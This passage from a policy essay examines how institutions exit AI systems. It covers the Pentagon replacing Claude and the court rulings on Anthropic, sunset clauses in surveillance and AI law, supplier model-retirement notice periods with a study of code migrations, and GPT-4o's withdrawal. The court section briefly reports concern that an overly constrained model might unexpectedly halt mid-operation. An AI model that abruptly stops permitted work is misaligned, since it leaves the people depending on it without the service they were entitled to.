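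Officials expected a quicker exit. Michael predicted minimal disruption because the department was already bringing in other models, MeriTalk reported. But Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said in Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) that it would take more than a month just to start moving off the Anthropic tools used for operations in Iran. In June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

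On 10 September, nine days after the deadline, Michael told reporters that "about 90% has transitioned" and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes him as adding that all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago". As quoted, the 90% could refer to systems, users or the amount of work, and what was left might differ greatly depending on which he meant.

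The Pentagon had stopped using Claude by early October, according to a BBC report of 5 October summarised by the Korean journalist 정 (2026) in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*. The report also covered Anthropic's other products. The Pentagon had planned to finish the removal by the end of August, but was late because Claude was part of several systems. The removal took about 220 days from Trump's order.

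That is much less than 12 to 18 months. Saunders's figure may have been too high, or it may fit replacing a whole system better than changing the model inside one. The Pentagon may also have hurried its approvals. It isn't clear whether it did the usual checks faster or did fewer of them.

It is also unclear whether the replacements are better or worse at the work. Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much more than Claude and found Grok much faster than either. Earlier, a contractor had told Reuters that Claude was the best model and that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Neither gave any measurements. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems. But this official was mostly complaining about the Pentagon's unclassified AI platform, which did not let users build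 agents or connect the AI to their email.

### What the courts decided

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had designated it under two different laws. A district judge in San Francisco suspended the government's measures on 26 March, and ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for publicly criticising it.

The federal appeals court in Washington heard the challenge to the other designation. On 8 April it refused to suspend the designation, citing the active military conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority thought Hegseth had acted reasonably and rejected the claim of retaliation, as reported in Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).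 The majority also found it "deeply sobering" that an overly constrained model might shut down unexpectedly and make an operation fail. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. A group of 17 former national security officials supported the request, arguing that the stated risk was a pretext. The case was still open in November.

The lawsuits concerned the designation and the wider bans that came with it, not the Pentagon's right to stop using Claude. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called it undisputed that the Pentagon may choose its own AI supplier, and the March injunction expressly allowed it to move to others. The Pentagon could therefore have stopped using Claude without labelling Anthropic a risk, and with much less disruption to other companies. Trade associations told the court that contractors had lost contracts, and that some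 needed to re-engineer what they sold to the government because Claude had helped produce it.

### Seven months under orders

The case shows that a large institution can withdraw an embedded AI system in about seven months when its leaders insist. The Pentagon had some advantages that a benefits agency might lack. The order came from the president, and rival suppliers were eager for the work. OpenAI announced a deal for the classified networks within hours of the blacklisting. Anthropic offered to keep providing its models and engineering help at nominal cost for as long as the transition required. Claude was also fairly easy to separate from the weapons. Kahn described it as more like a chatbot on top of existing software, with no ability to set off a weapon.

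The Pentagon also had to work on classified networks, during a war, with staff who disagreed with the decision, which made its task harder than most. So seven months is not typical, and an agency with a simpler system and a ready alternative might need only a few weeks.

Relying on one model made the exit slower. Michael told reporters that this reliance had been a mistake regardless of the dispute with Anthropic, because any single model might fall behind its rivals. If the Pentagon had approved a second model for classified work in 2025, some staff could have started moving in the first week. We can't be certain of that, but Stanley's estimate of more than a month just to start suggests that the lack of an alternative caused a significant delay.

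The Pentagon has since changed its approach. MeriTalk lists agreements with eight companies to put AI on classified networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Some of these mainly sell chips or computing services, so the Pentagon does not have eight interchangeable models to choose from. Smaller AI companies have also benefited. *Pentagon’s ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* (Stone, 2026) reports that generals and investors were suddenly calling them. Having more suppliers should make the next change of model easier, but it won't help much with workflows that staff have built around one model's behavior.

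Having more suppliers has not given the Pentagon a choice of ethical terms. Michael said the whole industry except Anthropic agreed to serve the department in the same way. The Pentagon can choose a faster or more accurate model, but under that policy it can't choose one whose supplier rules out particular lawful uses.

Anthropic's two limits were an ethical method, since they were rules about what the system could be used for. The Pentagon replaced them with reliance on the law and its own procedures. This may seem like a correction to people who think elected governments should set such limits, and a loss to those who think the law has fallen behind AI. Being able to stop using Claude made the change possible but didn't ensure it was an improvement. An institution that makes its AI easy to replace also makes it easier to avoid a supplier's ethical limits, which is one reason to ask whether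 some safeguards should be harder to change than the model.

These limits were easy to remove because they existed only in Anthropic's terms and ended when the Pentagon removed Claude. The limit on surveillance soon returned in another form. OpenAI first accepted the Pentagon's demand for flexibility, but added guardrails against surveillance after a backlash from its staff and the public, according to Scientific American. If those guardrails also depend on a contract, they could disappear the next time the Pentagon changes supplier.

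## Do sunset clauses keep technology decisions open?

The Pentagon stopped using Claude because the president ordered it to. Few institutions receive such an order, and a system that works tolerably well can stay in use for years because nobody has to decide whether to keep it. A sunset clause forces that decision, because it ends a law, power or permission on a set date unless someone renews it. Contracts can contain similar end dates, and suppliers set their own when they withdraw a model, but legislatures have used them for much longer.

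Suppose a state legislature lets the benefits agency use its appeals model indefinitely. To end its use, legal aid lawyers who think the model is unfair have to find a sponsor for a bill, get it through a committee, win votes in two chambers and get the governor to sign it. If they fail at any stage, the model stays. If the permission instead expires after three years, the agency and its supplier have to get a bill through the same stages to keep the model. The sunset clause therefore changes which side wins when the legislature does nothing, even if nobody has changed their mind about the model.

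### What expires

A sunset on a permission helps an institution withdraw a system. Once the agency's permission to use the model expires, for example, the agency has to decide appeals another way. A sunset on a restriction removes a protection. If a rule that every claimant gets a hearing expires, the agency can keep the model and stop holding hearings.

One statute can contain both kinds. In 2024 Congress passed the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act, which renewed a surveillance power for two years and required the FBI to audit every search of the collected data that used an American's details. The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) explains that the audit duty ends after two years, or when the attorney general certifies that the FBI has an auditing process of its own. The surveillance can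 continue until March 2027, so unless something replaced the audit duty, it can go on after that safeguard has ended.

A review clause is weaker than either kind of sunset because it requires only a report. If the legislature orders a review of the appeals model after three years, and the reviewers find that the model fails claimants with poor English, the agency can keep using it unchanged. A review is still useful for a safeguard that lawmakers want to keep but may need to update. It gathers the evidence, and the safeguard stays in force even if lawmakers are too busy to act.

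### The record of temporary laws

American states tried sunset clauses on a large scale in the 1970s. Colorado passed the first general sunset law in 1976, and more than 30 states had one within about five years. These laws abolished regulatory boards on set dates, typically four to twelve years apart, unless the legislature renewed them. Legislative staff or state auditors usually reviewed each board first and recommended whether to keep it, change it or let it expire.

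Legislatures mostly abolished small boards. Reviews took a lot of staff time, and closing a board that licenses a minor trade saves very little, so roughly a third of the states later repealed or suspended their sunset laws. Texas kept its law and has abolished dozens of agencies since 1977. The number of abolitions is a poor measure of success, though, since it leaves out boards that improve because a review is coming.

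Texas also shows what can happen when a deadline arrives and nobody is prepared. In 2019 its legislature failed to renew the State Board of Plumbing Examiners after lawmakers disagreed about moving the board's work to another department. Few of them wanted Texas to stop licensing plumbers, but the law now required it. Governor Greg Abbott kept the board going until 2021 with emergency powers dating from Hurricane Harvey in 2017.

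Legislators may also value these reviews for reasons that have little to do with a board's usefulness. A summary of the Mercatus Center's study *Sunset Legislation in the States* describes the reviews as a bargaining tool for limiting the executive's influence over state boards. Legislators could similarly hold up the renewal of an agency's expiring AI permission to get something unrelated.

In *Temporary Legislation* (2007), the legal scholar Jacob Gersen argues for a presumption in favour of temporary laws when lawmakers respond to a newly recognised risk, because they then know least and can expect to learn most. This is close to Collingridge's advice to prefer decisions that are easy to correct. Kysar (2011) disagrees, arguing that sunset clauses don't tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. Who is right seems to depend on whether anyone collects evidence between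 the first vote and the expiry date.

A sunset clause also affects whether a law passes, because legislators with doubts may accept a temporary law. This effect is hard to measure, since sponsors may add an expiry date to a bill because it is already in trouble. To address this, Fagan and Bilgel (2015), in *Sunsets and federal lawmaking*, used each legislator's number of children, which appeared to influence whether they chose a sunset. They estimated the average effect on a bill's chance of passing at 60%, and at about 20% for bills that already had a sunset. The method works only if a legislator's family size has no other connection with a bill's success, which is hard to be sure of.

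If they are even roughly right, an expiry date can lead an institution to adopt a system it would otherwise have rejected. That is good if the date is enforced and the trial is worth having, but bad if the system stays anyway, since some people will have voted for it only on the promise that it would end.

Whether a policy could really lapse on its sunset date depends largely on what would happen afterwards. *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* models renewal and concludes that it depends on the permanent policy that would otherwise apply, and on whether the legislators with the deciding votes could accept that policy, rather than on the temporary policy itself. By this reasoning, legislators would renew even a bad appeals model if the alternative was a queue of thousands, and they might let a fairly good one expire if the alternative was nearly as good.

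### Section 702 and its deadlines

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act is a useful test of sunset clauses because Congress has never made it permanent. It lets US intelligence agencies collect the phone calls, emails and other messages of foreigners abroad from American communications companies. A special court approves the procedures for up to a year at a time, rather than approving each target. According to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), the government had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025. When a target writes to an American, the agencies collect that message too, and the FBI can search the collection for Americans' messages without a warrant. Congress has argued mostly about these searches.

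Section 702 replaced the Protect America Act, an even more temporary law that was to last 180 days. After the attacks of September 2001, the Bush administration collected communications without going to the court. This became public in 2005, and the administration then sought the court's approval. In May 2007 the court began to require an individual decision on each target, which officials said took too many resources and left a gap in intelligence. Congress responded by passing the Protect America Act in August.

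| Deadline | What Congress did | What changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February 2008 | Let the Protect America Act lapse, then passed Section 702 in July | Existing orders continued; the new law gave the court a larger role |
| End of 2012 | Renewed Section 702 for five years | Only the date |
| End of 2017 | Renewed it in January 2018, after a short extension | The first significant limits on FBI searches |
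| End of 2023 | Extended it to April 2024 in the annual defence bill | Only the date |
| April 2024 | Renewed it for two years | More than 50 changes, some tightening the power and others widening it |
| April 2026 | Passed two short extensions | Only the date |
| June 2026 | Let it lapse | Existing orders continue, but the court can approve no new ones |

The 2018 renewal required the FBI to get a court order before reading the results of some searches in ordinary criminal investigations. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center, a policy institute that campaigns for stricter limits, told Congress that the FBI never complied with this rule in the six years it was in force (Goitein, 2026). So the deadline produced a new safeguard, but by her account the FBI was still not following it when the next deadline arrived.

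The next renewal was much harder to pass. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *After a bruising battle, FISA Section 702 lives On* recounts that the Senate approved it shortly after the midnight deadline, and that its two-year extension was the shortest of any renewal up to then. FBI staff now needed a supervisor's or lawyer's approval before searching for an American, and had to write down their reasons. Searches for politicians or journalists needed approval from the FBI's deputy director. Congress also permanently banned the collection of messages that merely mention a target.

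But the same law expanded the surveillance. It extended the programme to many more companies, including most with access to equipment that carries communications, and let the agencies collect information about international drug trafficking. It also let them use the data to vet foreigners travelling to the United States. An opponent who had waited six years for the deadline would have got some of the changes they wanted, but also a broader programme.

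FBI searches for Americans fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. Supporters can point to a fall of about 94% over three years. However, Goitein told Congress that the FBI had not tracked all its searches, so the true number could be much higher. We also can't tell from the totals how much of the fall came from the 2024 law and how much from the court or the FBI's own changes.

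In the 2024 law, Congress required the Justice Department's inspector general to report within 545 days on whether the FBI was complying, which reforms had produced any improvement, and whether each reform came from the statute, the court, the attorney general or the FBI's own choice. The report was therefore due in October 2025, six months before the power expired. A legislature should want this kind of evidence before renewing an AI permission.

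CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can’t quit* (2026) reported that supporters and critics still disagreed about how to interpret the numbers as the deadline approached. Another important piece of evidence, a March 2026 surveillance court ruling, was secret. The court renewed its approval for a year but, according to Senator Ron Wyden, also found major compliance problems. CyberScoop reported that the Justice Department appealed because the ruling stopped it from using certain tools to analyse communications. Senior senators from both parties asked the government to publish the ruling within 15 days, but it had still not done so in early December.

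In April 2026 the House rejected a five-year renewal of Section 702 and an 18-month one before passing an extension of about ten days (Michigan Public, 2026). At the end of the month it passed a three-year renewal by 235 votes to 191. The bill increased the criminal penalties for abuse, but ABC News expected it to have trouble in the Senate (*House passes 3-year FISA reauthorization that will face challenges in the Senate*, 2026). The Senate did not take it up, and the two chambers agreed on a six-week extension. President Trump then chose Bill Pulte, a mortgage official and loyalist, to lead the intelligence agencies temporarily, and Democratic support collapsed. On 11 June the House voted down another extension, and Section 702 lapsed the next day for the first time since 2008.

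The surveillance continued because, under the transition rules, the court's existing approvals last until they expire, and companies have to keep handing over messages. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) notes that the court had enforced similar orders after the Protect America Act lapsed in 2008. The Brennan Center put the fine for refusing at $250,000 a day or more. The collection can therefore continue until 17 March 2027, nine months after the law that authorised it ended.

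This probably helps explain why Congress let the deadline pass. In *Section 702 Surveillance Will Continue Until March 2027*, the Brennan Center accused supporters of trying to get a renewal without reforms by falsely warning that the surveillance would "go dark". Michigan Public reported that Glenn Gerstell, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency, agreed that the lapse was not "a horrific risk" but called it irresponsible to accept any risk that Congress could avoid.

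March will be a more serious deadline. Without a new law, the government will generally need a court order for each target, which requires showing probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. It could probably do this for only a small fraction of 350,000 people. Officials say more than 60% of the president's daily briefing draws on Section 702 (McDaniel, 2026, *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*).

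Section 702 had contained an expiry date for 18 years, but the effort to find alternatives was still at an early stage. On 6 June, six days before the lapse, two committee chairs asked the government to identify the targets it might lose and other ways of collecting intelligence on them. They also asked it to draft an executive order to fill the gap if necessary. Such an order could let some of the surveillance continue without Congress, even after a real expiry.

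The timing of the next vote has become part of the dispute. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, and supporters want to renew the power before the new Congress meets, possibly by attaching it to the annual defence bill. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports that Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee and a supporter, warned that waiting would produce "a very different 702". More than 25 civil society groups oppose renewing it through the defence bill and want Congress to require a warrant for searches about Americans. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Wyden said he had never felt so close to real reform. In early December Congress had still not decided whether to include the renewal in the defence bill.

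In 18 years, the deadlines have twice led Congress to rewrite the rules for the surveillance, but they have not ended it. We can't know what Congress would have done without them, since it also amends permanent laws. Still, the deadlines seem to have given critics an opportunity they would otherwise have had to create. But Section 702 is unusually controversial, and an appeals model in one state might not attract enough attention for anyone to use the opportunity.

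### Dates in AI law

Utah wrote an expiry date into one of the first American AI statutes. Its Artificial Intelligence Policy Act took effect on 1 May 2024 and created a state office for AI policy, along with a programme in which companies can test AI under temporarily relaxed rules. The legislature originally set the repeal for 1 May 2025, but in 2025 it moved the date to 1 July 2027.

A year was too short to learn much. The legislature meets early in the year, so it had to decide on the extension after about ten months, when few companies could have completed a test. Because there was hardly any evidence, the extension doesn't show that the office was a success or that renewal had become a habit. The 2027 decision will be a better test if the office has recorded what happened in its trials by then.

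The Utah programme also shows why lawmakers should state what happens to permissions still running when a law ends. If a company is halfway through a test when the office closes, it could lose its exemption overnight, or keep it with nobody left to supervise the test. The Section 702 transition rules at least dealt with this problem by keeping the court's supervision in force for as long as its orders last.

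The EU's AI Act relies on reviews instead of a sunset. Each year, the European Commission must consider whether to change the list of banned practices and the list of high-risk uses, which have to meet stricter requirements. It must also report on the Act as a whole by August 2029 and every four years after that, proposing amendments if necessary. The Act stays in force whatever the reports conclude. That is sensible for a law made up mostly of protections, because under a sunset clause they would lapse if a deadlocked parliament failed to renew them.

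The Act gives the Commission power to amend certain parts, including the list of high-risk uses, for five years from August 2024. The power then renews automatically for another five years unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. Although this provision has an end date like a sunset clause, it has the opposite default, because the power continues if nobody acts.

As passed in 2024, the Act applied most of its duties for high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. If a high-risk system was already on the market or in use by then, the duties apply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The aim of this exemption is reasonable, because a supplier may not have kept the records that the Act now requires, and forcing every old system to comply on one day could make institutions withdraw useful ones.

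But the exemption can give a supplier a financial reason to leave a system alone. For example, a tool that ranks job applicants might treat people with career breaks unfairly. A fairer design would be worth 5 to the supplier and cost 2 to build, but changing the design would also mean complying with the Act, which would cost another 4. The supplier would therefore lose 1 by improving the tool. If everyone had to comply by a fixed date, the supplier would owe the 4 either way and would gain 3 by improving the tool.

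The supplier may still make small repairs, as long as they don't count as a significant change to the design. This gives it a reason to keep patching a bad design instead of replacing it. The benefits agency's own approvals favour its old system in the same way.

The exemption is temporary for systems intended for public authorities, whose suppliers and users must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the systems have not changed. A European benefits agency would probably fall under this rule, because the Act treats AI used to decide who gets essential public benefits as high-risk. Redesigning its model in 2028 would only make the agency comply sooner. A private employer using the applicant-ranking tool has no such deadline.

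The rule is simpler for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Suppliers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, whether or not they change the models. This gives suppliers time to adjust without giving them a reason to leave a model unchanged.

Postponing the duties can also extend the exemption. The digital omnibus, a package of amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025, would start the duties by December 2027 for most high-risk uses and by August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. It would move the cut-off for existing systems to match. For most high-risk uses, suppliers would get up to 16 more months to bring out systems that could stay exempt as long as their designs don't change much. A legislature that wants to give suppliers more time can avoid this by keeping the original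 cut-off or setting an end date for every exemption.

### Routine renewal, lobbying and uncertainty

Kouroutakis and Ranchordás criticise the excessive and unjustified renewal of sunset clauses, including those on emergency powers that suspend ordinary rights. Renewal can become routine because the people who depend on a power prepare for the expiry date while others forget it. A routine renewal may do harm, since officials can then point out that the legislature has considered the system and approved it again. Section 702's renewal in 2012 was routine, but by 2026 its renewals were far from routine. The difference probably came more from public controversy and better-organised opponents than from the clause, which had not changed.

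Each deadline also brings back the lobbyists. The appeals model's supplier can afford to send people to the legislature every three years, while future claimants don't yet know they will be claimants. A permanent permission would not remove this imbalance, because the supplier could lobby against any proposed repeal. With a sunset clause, legal aid groups at least know when to turn up. In the Section 702 dispute, civil liberties groups have used the deadlines as energetically as the intelligence agencies.

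A stronger objection is that nobody will invest in something that may soon end. Suppose connecting the model to the agency's records costs a supplier $600,000. The supplier needs to recover $100,000 a year if it expects to stay for six years, but $200,000 a year if it can count on only three. The agency will pay more or attract fewer bidders. *Libertarian Paternalism, Path Dependence, and Temporary Law* (Ginsburg, Masur and McAdams, 2013) proposes temporary laws as a way to nudge people into trying a new arrangement, but it also considers the burden of switching twice, to the temporary rule and back, and the risk that temporary laws will be of lower quality.

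A deadline discourages some investment that would make a system hard to leave, such as software built around one model's output, and the agency shouldn't regret losing that. It should worry more about the supplier spending less on testing, or referees seeing no point in learning to supervise a model that might be gone in a year. *Sunset clauses and experimental regulations* (Ranchordás, 2015) argues that some temporary uncertainty may be necessary for laws to keep up with society, and that this can make the law more certain in the long run. The agency could plan more easily around a period of several years with a known decision date than around a permanent permission that a scandal could end at any time.

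### What an expiry date needs

A sunset clause can do more than schedule a vote if the legislature requires new evidence before renewal. The agency would have to start collecting this evidence before launch, while its referees still work without the model. Ranchordás (2021) warns in *Experimental Regulations and Regulatory Sandboxes* that badly designed legal experiments leave it unclear whether the new rule or something else caused the result, and whether the result would hold elsewhere. If the agency tries the model only on simple appeals in its most enthusiastic office, the legislature will learn little about how it would work in the rest of the state.

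The law should also state what happens if the required report is late or secret. If the legislature can renew anyway, the requirement is no stronger than a review clause. A better rule would allow only a short extension until the report was public. That rule would have suited the Section 702 dispute, where Congress voted repeatedly while an important court ruling stayed classified.

Someone other than the agency should judge the evidence. The FBI audit rule doesn't ensure this, because the attorney general, who can end the audits early, heads the department that the FBI belongs to. Who judges the evidence also matters when lawmakers tie expiry to an event instead of a date, which Gangur (2025) calls a conditional sunset in *A Framework for Conditional Sunset Clauses*. For example, a legislature could end the appeals model's permission once a fairer method had passed a trial. This fits provisional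 adoption better than a fixed date does, but if the agency ran the trial, it could keep its model by never finding that anything had passed. An auditor or court could judge the results more credibly, and a fixed date could still end the permission if no trial ever took place.

None of this will matter much if the agency can't work without the model when the permission ends. In the earlier example, the agency went from 13 referees to seven. If the permission expired, its queue would grow by 440 appeals a month, and few legislators would vote for that, regardless of the evidence. Keeping all 13 referees would make expiry a realistic choice but would eliminate the whole saving.

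A partial expiry would be cheaper. The law could provide that, without renewal, referees may use the model for only half of the 1,000 monthly appeals. A referee decides about 80 appeals a month unaided and 160 with the model, so the agency would need ten referees to keep up. It would still save three salaries compared with not using the model, and all ten referees would go on deciding some appeals by hand. If the legislature later ended the model's use altogether, the queue would grow by 200 a month instead of 440 while the agency hired three more referees.

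## What happens when a supplier retires a model?

A benefits agency that rents its model will face an end date even if its legislature never sets one. Institutions usually use a commercial model through an API (application programming interface), which lets their software send requests to the supplier's computers. The supplier first announces the model's deprecation, or coming withdrawal. From the retirement date, the agency's software receives an error message instead of a draft ruling.

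The agency can pin a model, which means always calling one exact, dated version, so that the model's behaviour stays the same from month to month. This works only until the supplier retires that version. An agency can keep an old copy of ordinary software running for years after the maker stops supporting it, but it can't do this with a model that runs only on the supplier's computers.

Retirement therefore prevents one kind of lock-in, in which an agency is still renting this year's model in 2036 out of habit. Whether the agency ends up with something better depends on how much warning it gets, how it uses that time, and what it moves to.

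### Notice and lifetimes

Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, which sells other companies' models through its cloud service, all publish rules on notice.

| Supplier | Ordinary models | Other models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | At least 60 days | No separate rule |
| OpenAI | At least six months | At least three months for specialised variants; possibly two weeks for previews |
| Microsoft | Date set at launch, with a reminder at least 60 days before | At least 30 days for previews |

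Anthropic's *Model deprecations* also lists the earliest possible retirement date for each current model, which gives customers more warning than the 60 days' notice alone. But Claude Haiku 4.5 passed that date in October 2026, so its users could now get 60 days' notice at any time.

OpenAI allows itself to shorten its notice periods for safety or compliance reasons. On 14 October 2026 it announced that four ordinary models, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, would shut down on 14 January 2027. That was three months' notice instead of six, and OpenAI gave no reason, as Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) pointed out.

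Microsoft's standard rule is the most predictable. Microsoft sets a model's retirement date 18 months after launch, stops accepting new customers for it after 12, and grants no extensions. That period may be shrinking, though. In a June 2026 schedule, Microsoft gave GPT-5.1, launched in November 2025, the full 18 months, but GPT-5.2, launched a month later, only 12.

Government customers get less time to test a replacement. In its separate cloud for US government work, Microsoft offers the replacement only about 30 days before the old model retires. An agency can try it in the ordinary commercial cloud about 90 days before retirement, but may not be allowed to put claimants' files there. When one version of GPT-4o retired on 31 March 2026, Microsoft automatically moved some government customers to GPT-4.1. Microsoft's June schedule listed GPT-4.1 for retirement on 14 October, six and a half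 months after the move.

A customer who buys access to a model through a company other than its developer may get different terms. In *Upcoming deprecation of GPT-4.1* (2026), the code-sharing site GitHub gave users of its Copilot programming assistant 25 days' notice before removing the model, although OpenAI, its developer, kept offering it for months afterwards.

Readers can also use Anthropic's table to calculate how long its models last. The lifetimes below run from the date in each model's name, which may be slightly earlier than its release.

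| Model | Date in name | Retirement | Lifetime | Notice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 3 | 29 February 2024 | 5 January 2026 | 22 months | 189 days |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 19 February 2025 | 19 February 2026 | 12 months | 114 days |
| Claude Opus 4 | 14 May 2025 | 15 June 2026 | 13 months | 62 days |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 5 August 2026 | 12 months | 61 days |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 30 November 2026 | 14 months | 61 days |
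| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 November 2025 | 22 January 2027 (planned) | Nearly 15 months | 60 days |

These lifetimes are short compared with the time official approvals take. If an agency needed a year to approve a model and started on the date in the model's name, it could have used Sonnet 4.5 for two months and Opus 4.1 not at all. The notice periods are short too. The Pentagon needed about 220 days to remove Claude, more than three times the 60 days' notice that Anthropic promises. Moving to a newer model from the same supplier should be easier, but an agency that learns of a retirement only from the supplier's email has little time to do more than a quick swap.

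### What programmers do with the notice

Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, studied how programmers responded when OpenAI, Anthropic and Google withdrew models. Kim searched GitHub for commits (recorded changes to a project's code) from 2024 to September 2026 whose descriptions combined the name of a retired model or service with words such as "migrate" or "shutdown". The search found 22,555 commits in 17,703 projects.

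Kim then matched the commits to the suppliers' published dates, leaving out changes that moved a project onto the retiring model. This left 5,139 commits, of which 3,933 concerned models or services that had already shut down. Two graduate researchers independently read a sample of 300 and agreed that only 62% were genuine migrations. Most of the others updated a list of models or mentioned the name for unrelated reasons. False matches were more common before a shutdown than after it, so Kim adjusted the results to allow for them.

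After this adjustment, 82% of migrations came after the shutdown date (95% confidence interval 79 to 84). Only 9% of these late migrations came within a week of the shutdown, and only 55% within three months. Popular projects did no better than obscure ones.

The two readers classed 40% of the genuine late migrations as repairs to a working product, 45% as planned changes with no mention of a fault, and 14% as tidying up. So roughly a third of all migrations were repairs made after the model had gone, which means the 82% figure is not the share of applications that broke. Some of the remaining projects may have been idle or may have stopped using the model before anyone edited the code.

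The length of notice seems to matter. When Anthropic gave 60 to 114 days' notice, 89% of migrations were late, compared with 13% when OpenAI gave a year's notice for its Assistants API, a service for building AI assistants. Kim estimates that multiplying the notice period by about 2.7 cuts the odds of a late migration by roughly three quarters.

The 13% is probably too low. OpenAI shut down the Assistants API on 26 August 2026, about a month before Kim stopped collecting data, and only 27% of late changes in the whole study came within a month. If the same was true here, the eventual figure would be nearer 36%, still far below 89%. But programmers may have planned earlier because they had to rewrite their code to leave the Assistants API, instead of just changing a model's name.

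Giving six months' notice instead of two may not make late migrations much less common. In Kim's unadjusted figures, an average of 89% of migrations were late across the six retirements with two to four months' notice, compared with 77% across the five with six to eight months'. Kim studied thousands of commits, but notice varies only between retirements, and Kim compared just 13 of those, so the evidence for its effect is much weaker than the number of commits suggests.

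How firm a shutdown date is may matter, as well as how much notice it gives. Google planned to shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash on 31 March 2026, then postponed the date to 1 June. Programmers moved away from the model at a steady 23 to 29 commits a week from February to July, with no rush before either date and no surge in fixes afterwards. By contrast, in the first week after each of three Anthropic shutdowns, the number of fixes was 25 times the usual level. Customers may have treated Google's date as movable, or Google may have switched the model off gradually. Kim couldn't tell which from the commits.

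When a supplier retires a model, requests to it usually return an error and the feature visibly stops working. But in 14 of 180 genuine migrations (8%), the application had hidden the failure. Some applications returned an empty result or an apology, and one program for identifying dogs answered "Golden Retriever" every time. The same fault could do serious harm in an appeals office. If the case software treated a missing recommendation as "no grounds to allow the appeal", it would respond to the model's retirement with a run of refusals that looked normal.

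The size of the repair depended on how much the programmers had built around the model.

| Type of application | Share of migrations | Median files changed | Median lines added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sends prompts only | 78% | 2 | 6 |
| Lets the model use tools or act as an agent | 13% | 5 | 63 |
| Fetches documents for the model to read | 8% | 7 | 155 |
| Uses a fine-tuned model | 2% | 14 | 693 |

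A fine-tuned model is one that the customer has trained further on its own examples. When the supplier retires the original model, the fine-tuned one usually stops working too, and the customer has to start the training again. The benefits agency's tool reads case files and statutes, so it belongs in at least the third row. Counting lines of code also leaves out most of the agency's work, which would be checking and approving the new model. Only 4.5% of the commit descriptions mentioned a set of tests, so many projects may have changed models without measuring what else changed.

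Even an easy swap can remove a setting that the customer relied on. Some models have a "temperature" setting, which controls how much their answers vary. An agency might turn it down so that similar appeals get similar drafts. Anthropic no longer accepts this setting in the latest version of its API, and OpenAI's *Changelog* records that GPT-6 Astra doesn't support custom values for it. An agency that switched to either would have to find another way to keep its drafts consistent.

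Programmers did not act sooner when they had an abstraction layer, software that lets a customer exchange one model for another without rewriting the application. In projects that already had a layer, 70% of migrations were late, compared with 72% in projects without one. Kim concludes that the layer still makes the repair smaller, but the medians don't clearly support this. Projects with an existing layer added a median of 20 lines, those that built one during the migration added 164, and those with none added eight. Projects with a layer may have been more complicated to begin with, so a fair test would compare similar applications.

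Only 8% of the 2,236 migrations that named a destination moved to a different supplier, and another 16% added a second supplier while keeping the first. Programmers whose applications had broken were no more likely to switch than the rest. Experience didn't seem to help much. In 85 projects that went through at least two retirements, 73% of migrations were late both the first time and on later occasions, although the later repairs came faster.

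Kim's sample is public code, much of it probably written by hobbyists and small teams. A benefits agency would have a contract, someone responsible for reading the supplier's emails, and claimants who complain when their appeals stall. It might act earlier, but it would also have far more to check. The study misses projects whose programmers changed models without naming the old one, and projects that ended when the model was retired. GitHub's search limits also cut off results from some of the busiest months. The figures are better evidence that people tend to put off this work than of how often an institution would miss the retirement date.

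### GPT-4o and its users

A programmer who moves to a new model mainly wants the application to work, but some people want to keep the old model itself. OpenAI learned how strongly they felt when it tried to withdraw GPT-4o, which it had launched in May 2024 and used as ChatGPT's default model for 451 days.

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI introduced GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users without notice. People protested on X under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored the model for paying customers. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised plenty of notice before any future withdrawal, as the programmer Simon Willison recorded on his blog.

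On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, 15 days later. OpenAI (2026) explained that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day and that newer models now had more of the warmth and creativity people had asked for. Campaigners objected that this was too little warning, and the #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) called the decision a "calculated breach of trust". According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business and education customers could keep GPT-4o inside their customised chatbots until 3 April.

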